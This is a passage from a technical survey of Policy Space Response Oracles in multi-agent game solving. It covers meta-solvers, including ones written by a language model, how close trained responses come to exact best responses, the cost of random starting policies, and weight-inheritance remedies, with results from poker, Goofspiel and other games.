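Their method, Global PSRO, trains several candidate policies in each round and keeps the one whose addition would lower this score the most. It starts with 16 mixtures, one from a standard meta-solver and 15 drawn at random, and trains a response to each. It then estimates the score of the population with each candidate added, using the same procedure as Anytime PSRO. Each round adds two policies to the population, the winning candidate and the opponent trained while scoring it.

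Random mixtures are useful because the best response changes only when the mixture crosses certain boundaries. In the example with A, B and C, the best response is C if the mixture puts less than ⅔ on A, and B if it puts more. A few scattered mixtures can therefore produce most of the responses worth considering, provided that none of the important regions between boundaries is very small.

The largest test was 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which two players bid cards to win prizes. The table shows the estimated population exploitability after different numbers of simulator steps, averaged over four runs.

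| Rule | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Global PSRO's score was already 0.160 after 38.4 million steps, lower than PSRO with the restricted equilibrium reached after four times as many steps. Its closest rival at the end was a version of NeuPL, a method that stores the whole population in one network, which scored 0.132. Anytime PSRO did much better than PSRO with the restricted equilibrium early on, but the two ended with about the same score. Projected replicator dynamics did worst throughout, so keeping some weight on every policy didn't help by itself in this game.

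Exact scores take a lot of computation in Goofspiel, so these figures are estimates that depend on how well another round of training could exploit each population. Global PSRO also did better in five-card Goofspiel, where the scores are again estimates, and in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, where they are exact. In Kuhn poker, the restricted equilibrium was as good or slightly better, probably because a few policies already cover most of this small game.

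The selection step appears to produce most of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues picked one of the 16 candidates at random, or trained only against the standard mixture, performance dropped more than in any of their other variations. Replacing the estimated scores with exact ones improved results only modestly.

One network produces all 16 candidates, taking the mixture as an extra input, so they don't require 16 times as many games. A second network scores them. In 13-card Goofspiel, each stage uses 2.4 million steps, the same as one ordinary response. Since a round adds two policies, the number of training steps per added policy is the same as in PSRO. But the 16 candidates share their 2.4 million steps, about 150,000 each, and depend on the network to apply what it learns from one mixture to another.

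Counting simulator steps also leaves out some of the computation. Global PSRO has to maintain 16 mixtures and train two networks that work across all of them, and Zhang and colleagues report no running times. The comparison is fair if simulation takes most of the time, but if computation on the networks does, Global PSRO's advantage could be smaller than the table suggests.

### Games that are not zero-sum

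Population exploitability is hard to compute outside two-player zero-sum games because the problem no longer has the min-max form. The restricted equilibrium is also hard to find there, and if players choose their strategies from different equilibria, the combination may not be an equilibrium.

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) uses correlated equilibrium instead. A trusted device draws a combination of policies from a known distribution and privately sends each player its own policy. No player can gain by doing something else as long as the others follow their instructions.

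Their example is two drivers at a junction who can each go or wait. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise independently, each goes with probability 1/11. They both wait 83% of the time and crash one time in 121. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to go is a correlated equilibrium and avoids both outcomes.

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities, so a solver can find one efficiently even with many players. There are usually infinitely many, and Marris and colleagues propose choosing the one that spreads probability most evenly over the combinations of policies. There is always exactly one such equilibrium.

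Joint PSRO (JPSRO) replaces the players' separate mixtures with one distribution over combinations of policies. For each policy that the device might recommend to a player, JPSRO trains a response to what the other players do when that recommendation occurs. A version that needs less computation trains one response per player and converges to a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation. The convergence results for both versions assume exact responses.

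Marris and colleagues tested the version that needs less computation, also with exact responses. In a trading game where both players receive the same payoff, every solver that computed a valid equilibrium of this weaker type reached the highest possible total, while the traditional PSRO solvers did not. However, the agents need a shared source of recommendations when they play, which is realistic for a cooperating team but not for strangers.

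### Meta-solvers written by a language model

People designed all of these rules by hand. Li, Schultz and colleagues automated the search for such rules in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best.

The search covered the code of two functions, one that produces the mixture new policies train against and one that produces the mixture the researchers evaluate at the end. Both initially returned uniform weights. A candidate's score was its exploitability after a fixed number of rounds in four games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice.

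The result, SHOR-PSRO, builds on regret matching, an older method that plays the restricted game against itself many times. For each policy, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that policy would have done than the current mixture, and it weights the policies in proportion to their positive totals. SHOR-PSRO adds several features, including a component that favours the policies with the highest current payoffs. This component's share of the mixture falls from 30% to 5% over the first 75 rounds.

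Li and colleagues then removed the features one at a time and found that several had no benefit outside the four games used in the search. They wrote a simpler rule by hand, PM-PSRO, that keeps the core. If *u_s*(*k*) is policy *k*'s payoff at step *s* and *ū_s* is the plain average over all policies in the population, the next weights are

$$x_{t+1}(k) \propto \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{s \le t} \big(u_s(k) - \bar{u}_s\big)\Big).$$

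The solver runs for 1,000 steps, plus 20 for each policy added since the start, and returns the weights averaged over all steps.

The tests compared SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO with uniform weights, the restricted equilibrium, projected replicator dynamics, ordinary regret matching and AlphaRank, a rule based on evolutionary dynamics. They used the four games from the search and 14 others, drawn from variants of poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, Battleship and Colonel Blotto (a game about dividing troops between battlefields). SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO both ranked in the top three in every game and had the lowest exploitability in 12 of the 18. They also beat the established rules in thousands of randomly generated games with three to five players.

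Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the training mixture by using SHOR-PSRO's evaluation rule for training as well. Exploitability in the 14 new games typically rose to about three and a half times its original level. Simplifying SHOR-PSRO into PM-PSRO made much less difference, typically lowering exploitability in those games by about 13%.

The language model could have used information from outside the table, since its instructions described a function that computes best responses in the full game and the code gave it access to the game. SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO use neither, so Zhang and colleagues' worst-case theorem applies to them too. Li and colleagues did not compare either rule with Anytime PSRO or Global PSRO, which do use information from outside the table. They also ran the search only once, so another run might have produced a quite different rule.

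Li and colleagues used exact best responses and exact payoffs throughout, which limited them to games with fewer than 350,000 distinguishable situations. Exact calculation keeps the noise of reinforcement learning out of the comparison between meta-solvers, but nobody yet knows whether the new rules still perform better when the responses are imperfect. Training errors could easily outweigh a difference of 13%.

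## How close trained responses come to best responses

Li and colleagues could use exact best responses in their comparison of meta-solvers because their games were small. In larger games, responses come from training, and errors in training affect both the population and the scores researchers use to judge it.

### Why exact responses are out of reach

To compute an exact best response, a program has to go through the whole game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves and chance events. In Leduc poker this takes about 30 microseconds, according to *Approximate exploitability*. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, which makes the calculation barely feasible. The no-limit version has around 10¹⁶⁰, too many for any computer to visit.

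Hidden information adds to the difficulty. A poker player cannot distinguish situations that differ only in the opponent's cards, so the player has to choose the same action in all of them. The best action depends on how likely each hand is given the opponent's betting, which in turn depends on which policy the opponent drew from the mixture. In the Kuhn poker example, the learner only had to weigh a jack against a king. In Texas hold'em, the opponent can hold more than a thousand pairs of cards, and every bet changes the probability of each. When the mixture changes in the next round, these probabilities change too, and the learner has to solve the planning problem again.

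Reinforcement learning samples games rather than going through all of them. Training may end while the policy is still improving, or reach a policy that no small change improves. It may also never sample the winning line of play.

### When training misses the winning reply

Let σ be the current mixtures and π̂_i the response that training produces for player *i*. The most that the player could gain by switching splits into two parts:

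$$\underbrace{\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)}_{\text{true gain}} = \underbrace{u_i(\hat{\pi}_i, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)}_{\text{measured gain}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\hat{\pi}_i, \sigma_{-i})}_{\text{oracle error}}$$

The oracle error is never negative, so the measured gain is a lower bound on the true gain, apart from sampling noise.

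Measured NashConv can miss the entire true value. In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, after one addition, the equilibrium of the restricted game was all paper, and scissors would have earned 1 point against it. Suppose that training misses scissors and returns paper again for both players. The measured gains are then 0, so the loop stops with a measured NashConv of 0, although the true value is 2.

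The same distinction limits what theorems about the loop can guarantee. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) proves a convergence rate for a method that keeps adjusting its mixtures while the populations grow. The rate applies only to exploitability by policies already in the populations. For the all-paper mixture, that part is 0 because all of its exploitability comes from an undiscovered policy.

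In finite two-player zero-sum games, if the oracle error is always at most ε, the final NashConv is at most 2ε. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) includes a short proof. When the loop stops, the trained response earns no more than the current mixture. The true best response earns at most ε more than the trained one, so neither player can gain more than ε by switching.

The value of ε is usually unknown. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) applies the loop to a game in which one oracle picks the best attacker from a finite library and the other trains a policy by deep reinforcement learning. The attacker's response is exact, but the trained one has no known error bound, so the paper describes its result as an "empirical equilibrium". The exception is a trained policy that allows no captures, which must be a best response because the number of captures cannot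 fall below zero. In any game, a response that reaches a known limit on the payoff is a best response for the same reason, but few responses reach such a limit.

### Resource-bounded equilibrium

In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) proposed a weaker description of where such a loop ends. They trained pairs of neural networks, one to generate fake data and the other to detect it. This game has so many policies that even an ε-best response is generally infeasible to find.

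A resource-bounded best response is the best policy that a player's search can find within its computing budget. A pair of mixtures is a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium if neither player's search, run once against the other player's mixture, finds a policy that earns more than the player's own mixture.

By this definition, always playing paper is an equilibrium for players whose search can find only rock and paper. Whether a result qualifies therefore depends on the search as much as the game, and one that does may still be very exploitable. A larger search budget can expose a false equilibrium by letting players find scissors. Oliehoek and colleagues also caution that steady progress in their sense means being secure against more and more of the opponent's policies. The worst-case payoff can still fall, because the next policy found may be very damaging.

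Because training involves chance, a single run can miss an improvement that exists. If each run has a 10% probability of finding one, a loop that stops after one failed run will stop too early 90% of the time. Ten independent runs would all fail about 35% of the time.

### Training an attacker to measure the error

In *Approximate exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind developed a general way to search for a missing best response. They froze the policy under test and trained an attacker against it, using a neural network and tree search.

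At each decision, the attacker samples the hidden information, such as the opponent's cards. It has access to the frozen policy, so it can calculate exactly how probable each hand is given the moves so far. It simulates many continuations from these samples and favours the moves that do well in them. The network then learns to predict the search's choice and the result of the game, which improves later searches. The search doesn't use the opponent's real cards, because a best response can't depend on information hidden from the player.

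In small games, the attacker came fairly close to an exact best response. Against a Leduc poker policy trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, its total winnings from the two seats were 4.46, or 93% of the true NashConv of 4.78. Against a random policy, it reached 86% of the true value with a network and over 99% when it stored a separate value for every situation.

A larger test used no-limit Texas hold'em with only four betting options. Timbers and colleagues chose very simple policies whose exploitability they could work out by hand, and compared their attacker with local best response, an older method that combines a short search with a hand-written estimate for poker. The figures are in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game:

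| Policy under attack | Learned attacker | Local best response | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Plays at random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Each method missed about a third of the exploitability in a case where the other found nearly all of it. Local best response does well against the policy that always calls because its estimate assumes the opponent will always call. Both methods give lower bounds on exploitability, so a researcher can run several attackers and keep the highest score.

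Timbers and colleagues also attacked agents they had trained with AlphaZero. In chess, the attacker beat a version from early in training, after 50,000 batches of data, but failed against versions with 100,000 or more. They think the attacker had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against these later versions. It almost certainly missed better replies, since the chess agent could beat the program Stockfish at level 5 but at no higher level.

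In Go, the attacker beat an agent that had won every game against two established Go programs. Giving the agent more time to search slowed the attacker's discovery of the exploit but did not prevent it. The attacker learned to reach a position that the agent evaluated as winning, where the agent passed and then lost under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones (those that cannot escape capture) and awarded the game to the agent. So the attacker had found a best response in the game as programmed, but the weakness it exploited would not matter much in ordinary play.

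One such attack used 68 of Google's specialised chips for a day. A PSRO run needs a new response for each player in every round, so an attack like this takes far too much computation to serve as a routine oracle, and researchers mostly reserve strong attackers for the final evaluation. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), for example, trained separate attackers for each seat against an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, the attackers' reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against later versions of the agent. The agent may have improved, but the chess result shows that an attacker's reward can also fall because exploits have become harder to learn.

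### Sharing training games between players

Standard PSRO trains each player's response on a separate set of games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) instead compute every player's response from one set of games in which all players follow their current mixtures. With two players, this halves the number of training games.

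The drawback is that the data cover only actions that the current mixtures play. If a player's mixture never bets with the jack in Kuhn poker, no recorded game shows how the opponent responds to that bet, so the calculation may miss a profitable bluff or overestimate the value of a bad one.

The poker experiments ran for 100 rounds with 10,000 training games per response, which the new method shared between the players, and measured NashConv exactly. In Kuhn poker, the data covered every situation and the new method stayed close to PSRO. In Leduc poker, it stalled at a higher NashConv while PSRO continued to improve. The experiments used a planning calculation instead of neural networks, so the stall came from missing data rather than the usual problems of training a network.

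Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek tried three remedies. One is a cautious version that copies the current mixture wherever data are scarce. It did better than the plain version but clearly worse than PSRO, even when they chose the best threshold for scarcity in every round, which nobody could do in practice.

In another version, the players depart from their mixtures with probability δ at each decision during data collection. Random departures helped most at δ = 0.1 and made results worse above 0.4. Departures that follow the response currently in training worked much better. They did best at δ = 0.5 and came close to PSRO's NashConv with half as many training games. They also led to faster improvement than PSRO in the early rounds, perhaps because each player was already training against something like the opponent's next policy.

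The last remedy adds separately trained responses every tenth round. It matched PSRO and used only about 10% more games than the fully shared version. A few accurate responses may therefore be enough to correct many rough ones, at least in Leduc poker.

Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek also give a guarantee. If each response is within ε of the best reply to the perturbed mixtures, the loop ends at a point where no player can gain more than ε + 2*R*δ, where *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. This bound is very weak at the settings they used, so the evidence for the method is the experiments rather than the theorem. With δ = 0.5 the bound is ε + *R*, and no player in any game can gain more than *R*. With δ = 0.1 in Leduc poker, where a player can win or lose up to 13 chips, 2*R*δ is 5.2, which is more than the NashConv of random play. The proof also treats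 δ as a limit on the change in a player's behaviour over the whole game, although the departures can occur at every decision and add up.

Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek could not compute exact scores in three games with continuous movement, so they trained three attackers for each agent, with twice the usual number of games, and kept the best. By this measure, the version with targeted departures did about as well as PSRO, but both scores are lower bounds, so the true values could differ more.

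### Fixed budgets and growing populations

A growing population is another source of error, because most implementations give each response a fixed number of training games. Liu and colleagues point out that these games have to cover more and more opponents. With a budget of 20,000 games and equal weights, going from 10 opponents to 100 cuts the games against each one from 2,000 to 200. Later responses may therefore do badly against some of the opponents they trained on. The problem is smaller when the equilibrium mixture concentrates on a few policies.

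Their remedy is to keep a limited window of policies, about 30 in Leduc poker and Goofspiel. Once the window is full, each new policy replaces an old one. The method uses results recorded during training to sort the policies into layers, starting with those that an equilibrium would use, and removes the weakest member of the last layer. Ranking policies by their average result would be unreliable, since a policy that loses to most others might still be the only one that beats the strongest.

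In Leduc poker, the window method gave slightly lower exploitability than the best competing method and much lower than the rest. Removing the limit or dropping policies at random made results clearly worse. Standard PSRO took 2.6 times as long as the window method in Leduc poker and 6.2 times as long in three-player Goofspiel, though much of the difference comes from the window method skipping the payoff simulations.

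Liu and colleagues measured the finished mixtures, not the error of each response, so the experiment doesn't prove that the responses came closer to best responses. The window changes the choice of opponents as well as the practice against each one. Using a window also gives up the convergence guarantee, which depends on keeping every policy in the population. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a window of two policies could never hold the equilibrium, which mixes all three moves.

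Researchers have found a simple source of error in the training software. An optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, keeps a record of its recent adjustments, and most public PSRO code carries this record over into the next round. Clearing the record between rounds generally improved results. Published comparisons of meta-solvers may therefore include some avoidable training error.

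### Policies written as programs

An oracle can write a program instead of training a network. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) the rules of a game and the code of the opponents' policies, or a summary of that code, and asked it to write a program that would beat those opponents. They compared a single attempt, up to ten revisions, and a long evolutionary search with AlphaEvolve.

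One test was Leduc poker in matches of 100 hands, where a policy can learn from the opponent's earlier play. The test opponents were a policy that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and a near-equilibrium policy computed by CFR+, a standard poker algorithm. After 20 rounds, the results per match were:

| Source of the policies | Average return | Largest average loss to a test opponent |
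|---|---|---|
| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Language model with revisions | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Language model, single attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| CFR+ | 39.8 | 0.0 |

More search improved results on both measures, which is good evidence that the quality of the oracle matters. The AlphaEvolve programs also lost far less than the reinforcement learning policies. In rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs from past competitions, the reinforcement learning version lost to its worst opponent by an average of 423 points, while the AlphaEvolve version's largest loss was 25. Purely random play would break even on average against any opponent.

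These losses are weak evidence about exploitability, because none of the opponents was built to attack the policy under test. In the poker matches, the largest loss always came against the CFR+ policy, which plays a fixed strategy. Timbers and colleagues had earlier found that a CFR+ policy took only 30% of the available winnings from a highly exploitable Leduc agent, so a program that loses little to CFR+ could still lose heavily to an opponent designed to beat it.

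The revision procedure stops as soon as the program at least breaks even against the current mixture, rather than aiming for a best response. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the equilibrium mixture already breaks even against itself, so a program that only meets this standard may not be an improvement.

Some of the model's skill also comes from general knowledge, which was enough to beat many of the competition programs in rock-paper-scissors. A version with no information about its opponents had an average return of 135, compared with 51 for the AlphaEvolve version, but its largest loss was 614. Information about the opponents mainly protected against heavy defeats. Newer language models may well write better responses, but nobody has yet measured how far programs written by language models are from exact best responses.

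Ke, Li and colleagues used a similar oracle to write heuristics, which are quick rules for problems too hard to solve exactly, in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026). One player, the solver, writes rules for problems such as packing items into bins or planning delivery routes. The other, the generator, writes programs that produce difficult examples. The payoff is the percentage by which the quantity being minimized, such as the number of bins, exceeds a reference value. The solver tries to reduce this percentage, and the generator tries to increase it.

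After eight rounds, the heuristics outperformed those the same search produced from a fixed source of examples. On a hard set of packing problems where the items arrive in order of size, the gap fell from 40.0% to 12.5%. In the largest group of delivery problems, it fell from 25.7% to 13.7%. The advantage remained when both methods had the same running time.

The results show that adaptive opponents are useful even when the responses are rough. They are weaker evidence of how rough the responses are, because Ke and colleagues also used approximate responses to estimate exploitability. Their solver programs fill in just one rule, such as a score for each bin, inside a fixed procedure, so even a perfect search would find only the best response among programs of this form.

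### When an improving response is enough

Defenders of PSRO can reply, citing Bighashdel and colleagues, that some chance of finding an improving policy is enough in a finite game with an equilibrium mixture.

A best response isn't always the most useful strategy to add. In Zhang and Sandholm's number-naming game, the exact oracle climbs one number at a time, although any higher number would also win. With a shared population and a million numbers, it could need almost a million rounds to reach the top, while an oracle that picked a higher number at random would need about 14 on average.

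The reply fails if the search has no chance of finding the improvement. The chess attacker may have had no chance, since it saw no wins to learn from. The plain shared-data method had no chance of finding a profitable action that never appeared in the data. Departures from the mixture help because they give every action some chance of appearing.

Accepting any improving response can also fail when the mixture is not an equilibrium of the restricted game. In McAleer and colleagues' game with policies A, B and C, B and C are both improving responses to an equal mixture of A and B. C is the best response, but an oracle that accepts any improvement might return B, which is already in the population, and the loop would make no progress. The difference between an improving response and a best response therefore matters more with uniform weights or projected replicator dynamics than the convergence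 argument suggests.

Even with an equilibrium mixture, the argument shows only that the method eventually succeeds, and real runs stop after perhaps 100 rounds. Small improvements are also hard to recognise. With payoffs of 1 and −1, a true gain of 0.02 may be barely distinguishable from luck after 10,000 games. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many games, not counting those used to train the response.

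## What random starting policies cost

Training usually starts from randomness in two places. Lanctot and colleagues begin each player's population with a policy that picks moves uniformly at random, which Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, describe as the common choice. In every round, the neural network trained as the next response may also begin with random weights and have to learn the game from scratch. Random weights can waste far more training than the random policy because they return in every round, while the policy enters the population only once.

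### Responding to random play

The first response trains only against random play, and what works there may fail against anybody else. Take the first player in Kuhn poker, and suppose the opponent chooses every action with probability ½, whatever its card. The first player's average winnings, in chips, are:

| Card | Bet | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −½ | −1 |
| Queen | ½ | 0 |
| King | 1½ | 1½ |

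Always betting is therefore a best response, and it wins half a chip per hand. Against an opponent who folds the jack and calls with the queen or king, it loses a third of a chip per hand. With perfect play, the first player loses only 1/18 of a chip per hand.

*Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) describes similar behaviour in a cooperative task. One player controlled the rear leg of a simulated cheetah and the other controlled the front leg, and both received more reward the faster it ran. In the early rounds, the rear player learned to lift its unskilled partner up so that the partner disturbed the run less. Real cooperation began once the front player had improved. After 16 rounds the pair did better on average than pairs trained by self-play, so the early behaviour did no lasting harm.

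In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, where rock wins 2 points against scissors, starting from a uniformly random policy takes one more round than starting from rock. Against random play, rock has an expected payoff of ⅓, paper 0 and scissors −⅓. The loop therefore adds rock, then paper, then scissors, while a start from rock needs only the last two. NashConv is ⅔ for the random policy, 2 after each of the first two additions and 0 after the third, so the random policy is less exploitable than the mixtures of the next two rounds.

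Even the need for this extra round depends on the meta-solver. Once the population holds the random policy, rock and paper, the restricted game has many equilibria. One is to always play paper. Another is to play the random policy three quarters of the time and paper one quarter, which gives (¼, ½, ¼), the equilibrium of the full game. If the meta-solver happened to return this mixture, PSRO would finish after two additions.

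In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, uniformly random play is already the equilibrium, so no response can improve on it and a loop that started there would stop immediately. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPL*, therefore began their rock-paper-scissors experiment with a policy that strongly favoured rock.

A random start does more damage when the players need to communicate. The 2024 experiments by Liu and colleagues included a trading game that Marris and colleagues had used to test correlated equilibria. A random partner ignores the messages it receives, so every message is an equally good response, and an oracle that spreads its choices evenly over equally good actions makes no progress. Liu and colleagues therefore had to start this game from a different policy. The standard oracle in the OpenSpiel library always picks the first of several equally good actions, which lets the players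 coordinate by accident. Liu and colleagues say this is why their results for Joint PSRO differ from those of Marris and colleagues.

### The bigger-number game

Zhang and Sandholm's number-naming game is the clearest case of a random start that leaves the loop with an enormous amount of work. The player who names the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one.

Suppose the players can name any number from 0 to 7, and both start with 0. Naming 1 earns 2 points against 0, while anything higher earns only 1, so both players add 1. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, the only equilibrium is for both to name 1, and the best response to that is 2. The loop continues and adds 7 in the seventh round. Until then, NashConv is 4, because each player could gain 2 points by going one higher. It drops to 0 once both have 7.

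The loop climbs no faster from any other pair of starting numbers. If *m* is the highest number in the opponent's mixture, then *m* + 1 beats everything in the mixture and earns the bonus against *m*. Larger numbers also win every time, but without the bonus, so the best response is at most *m* + 1. The highest number in either population therefore rises by at most one per round.

When the loop starts from two random numbers out of *n*, both are in the lower half a quarter of the time, and the loop then needs at least *n*/2 rounds. On average, the higher of the two is about two thirds of the way up, so about a third of the numbers remain above it.

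This is slow because *n* can be huge even when the game has a short description. The players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's choices, so *k* digits give *n* = 2*ᵏ*. Determining the winner only requires tracking whether the two numbers are equal, differ by exactly one or differ by more, and in which direction, which takes about five states per digit. With 20 digits, the game has around 100 states, but the loop needs about 350,000 rounds on average.

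The random start in Zhang and Sandholm's theorem is a number that the player draws once and then names in every game. They distinguish this from the uniformly random policy, which draws a new number each game. Starting from that policy would make the game easy. The highest number earns 1 point on average against it, more than any other number, so the first response is already the equilibrium.

The theorem therefore shows that the loop can still be slow when the starting policies are drawn at random. The slowness comes from the bonus for winning by exactly one, not from the randomness, so the loop would take just as long if a designer deliberately started it from a low number.

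Zhang and Sandholm's other results depend on the starting policies to different degrees. In one game, a player writes a string of *k* binary digits and the other tries to guess it. The equilibrium must mix all 2ᵏ strings, so the loop takes exponentially many rounds from any deterministic start, although it gets within ε of equilibrium after about 1/ε rounds. For a simpler class of games, in which both players see everything and no position can be reached in two ways, their proof of exponentially many rounds assumes a badly chosen start and the worst possible choice among tied policies. The proof also fails if the loop adds only responses that gain at least some fixed amount.

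### Random policies in practice

These constructions seem far from typical, since Zhang and Sandholm themselves remark that tens or hundreds of rounds usually suffice. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) suggest a reason in *Pipeline PSRO*: large parts of a game tree may follow from weak actions, so a population can play well without covering them.

Evidence on adding random policies later in the run is mixed. McAleer and colleagues found that, on randomly generated payoff tables, PSRO did better than adding policies at random. But Wellman and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Jordan and others, which found that even adding random policies could speed up the search substantially in a simple auction.

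Both results make sense because a best response to the current mixture need not belong to the final equilibrium. McAleer and colleagues prove that in a symmetric zero-sum game, if the population lacks some of an equilibrium's policies, at least one of the missing policies breaks even or better against the current mixture. But the best response is generally a different policy, and a random draw may find an equilibrium policy that best responses keep missing. In the bigger-number game with eight numbers and a shared population that starts at 0, adding unused numbers at random takes four additions on average to find 7, while adding best responses takes seven. With a million numbers, random additions would still take about half a million rounds.

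Some randomness within a trained policy can help as well. Suppose the population starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors. The exact best response is to always play paper, which loses 1 point per game to scissors. A roughly trained response might play paper 80% of the time and the other moves 10% each, and would lose only 0.7 points per game to scissors. Liu and colleagues use this example to explain why their approximate method was ahead of a version with exact responses for the first 20 rounds of Leduc poker.

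Starting the population with a random policy often adds little overhead. The policy takes up one row of the payoff table, and an equilibrium solver can stop using it as soon as better policies exist. A meta-solver that weights policies uniformly keeps it in training permanently, but that is a reason to choose a different meta-solver.

### Learning the basics again in every round

Random network weights are a more serious problem. Lanctot and colleagues warned that a response trained from scratch may have to relearn much of the basic behaviour from earlier rounds. In a first-person game, for example, each new network has to learn to recognise walls and opponents before it can learn any strategy. If each response takes 100,000 games to train and 60,000 of them go on these basics, a run of 50 rounds uses three million games to relearn them.

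Later rounds also make the basics harder to learn, because the opponents get stronger. A network that cannot yet move properly may lose every game against a skilled team and so have no successes to learn from. The attacker that never won against the stronger chess agents had a similar problem.

Liu and colleagues saw this happen in capture-the-flag with two teams of two. Each player sees only part of the map, and a team earns 10 points for bringing the opponents' flag home and loses 10 when the opponents do the same. After each round of their method, they trained new policies to exploit the current mixture. Some started with entirely random weights. Others reused two parts of the population's network, one that processes what the player sees and one that stores information from earlier observations, and had to learn only how to use them.

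The policies with inherited parts still produced profitable responses in rounds where the randomly initialised ones failed. Liu and colleagues conclude that the standard loop would have stopped after three rounds, even though improvements still existed. They kept the best of six runs, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the failure. By the sixth round, even the inherited parts no longer led to an improvement.

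Starting from random weights can thus cause the error described in the previous section, in which a weak oracle makes an exploitable mixture look like an equilibrium. However, the inherited parts came from the same population that the new policies were trained to beat, and had already been used in many games against those opponents, so the experiment doesn't show whether general pre-training on other tasks would have worked as well.

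### Training several policies at once

One remedy is to start training later responses before the earlier ones have finished. Lanctot and colleagues proposed this method, called Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, in the original PSRO paper. The user fixes the number of levels in advance, and all levels train at the same time. Level 0 plays at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture of the levels below it. The training processes periodically exchange copies of their policies through a shared disk. These copies are always slightly out of date, so the method trades some accuracy for speed.

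McAleer and colleagues point out that the method needs a separate process for every policy in the final population, and a large game may need hundreds. The method also keeps training the lower levels after they stop improving. When a low level switches between nearly equal responses, every level above it faces a new opponent. In random payoff tables, the method rarely converged unless the researchers carefully reduced the size of its updates over time.

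Pipeline PSRO avoids both problems by freezing policies one at a time. With three active policies, for example, the lowest trains against the equilibrium mixture of all frozen policies. The second trains against a mixture that can also include the lowest active policy, and the third trains against one that can include both lower active policies. When the lowest stops improving, the algorithm freezes it, the second takes its place, and a new policy joins at the top.

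A policy therefore gets a head start while it is higher up, then finishes training against opponents that no longer change. This last stage preserves PSRO's convergence guarantee. McAleer and colleagues expect the speed-up to be less than proportional to the number of processes, because early training is against opponents that are still changing. The method mainly saves elapsed time, since a new policy at the top still has to learn the basics.

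Pipeline PSRO beat all existing programs at Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of Stratego whose game tree has about 10⁵⁰ positions. Those programs were weak and could not beat even intermediate human players.

Parallel training can also prevent convergence. Rectified PSRO, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains several responses at once, one for each policy in the current equilibrium. Each response trains only against opponents that its assigned policy beats or ties. McAleer and colleagues show the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors that has a fourth move, which earns ⅖ against each of the other three. Starting from rock, the algorithm adds paper and then scissors. The learner assigned to rock next trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors, where rock earns ½ and the fourth move only ⅖, so training returns rock. The same happens for paper and scissors.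 The algorithm stops without finding the fourth move, although double oracle would add it in the next round.

### Inheriting and merging weights

A simpler remedy is to copy the weights of an earlier policy into the new network. According to *Fusion-PSRO* (Lian, 2024), OpenSpiel's implementation of PSRO does this by default. The complaint about starting from scratch therefore applies to PSRO as Lanctot and colleagues described it, but not to every implementation.

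Lian objects that starting from an earlier policy restricts exploration. Suppose an earlier poker policy has learned to bet with the jack only once in a thousand times. In 10,000 games of Kuhn poker as the first player, a successor initialized from that policy gets the jack about 3,300 times and, at its initial rate, would bluff about three times. A new network that starts near even probabilities would bluff about 1,700 times. If bluffing has become profitable against the new mixture, the successor may bluff too rarely to learn this.

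How much a random starting policy matters depends on how far the mixture moves between rounds. In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, the mixture jumps from all rock to all paper, so the old response is useless. Wellman and colleagues note that projected replicator dynamics, which gives every policy a minimum weight, limits such jumps and makes a learner less likely to discard what the previous one learned.

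Lian's alternative is to average the weights of several earlier policies. The method selects the tenth of the population with the highest probabilities in the current equilibrium, but always at least two policies and at most four. It then computes

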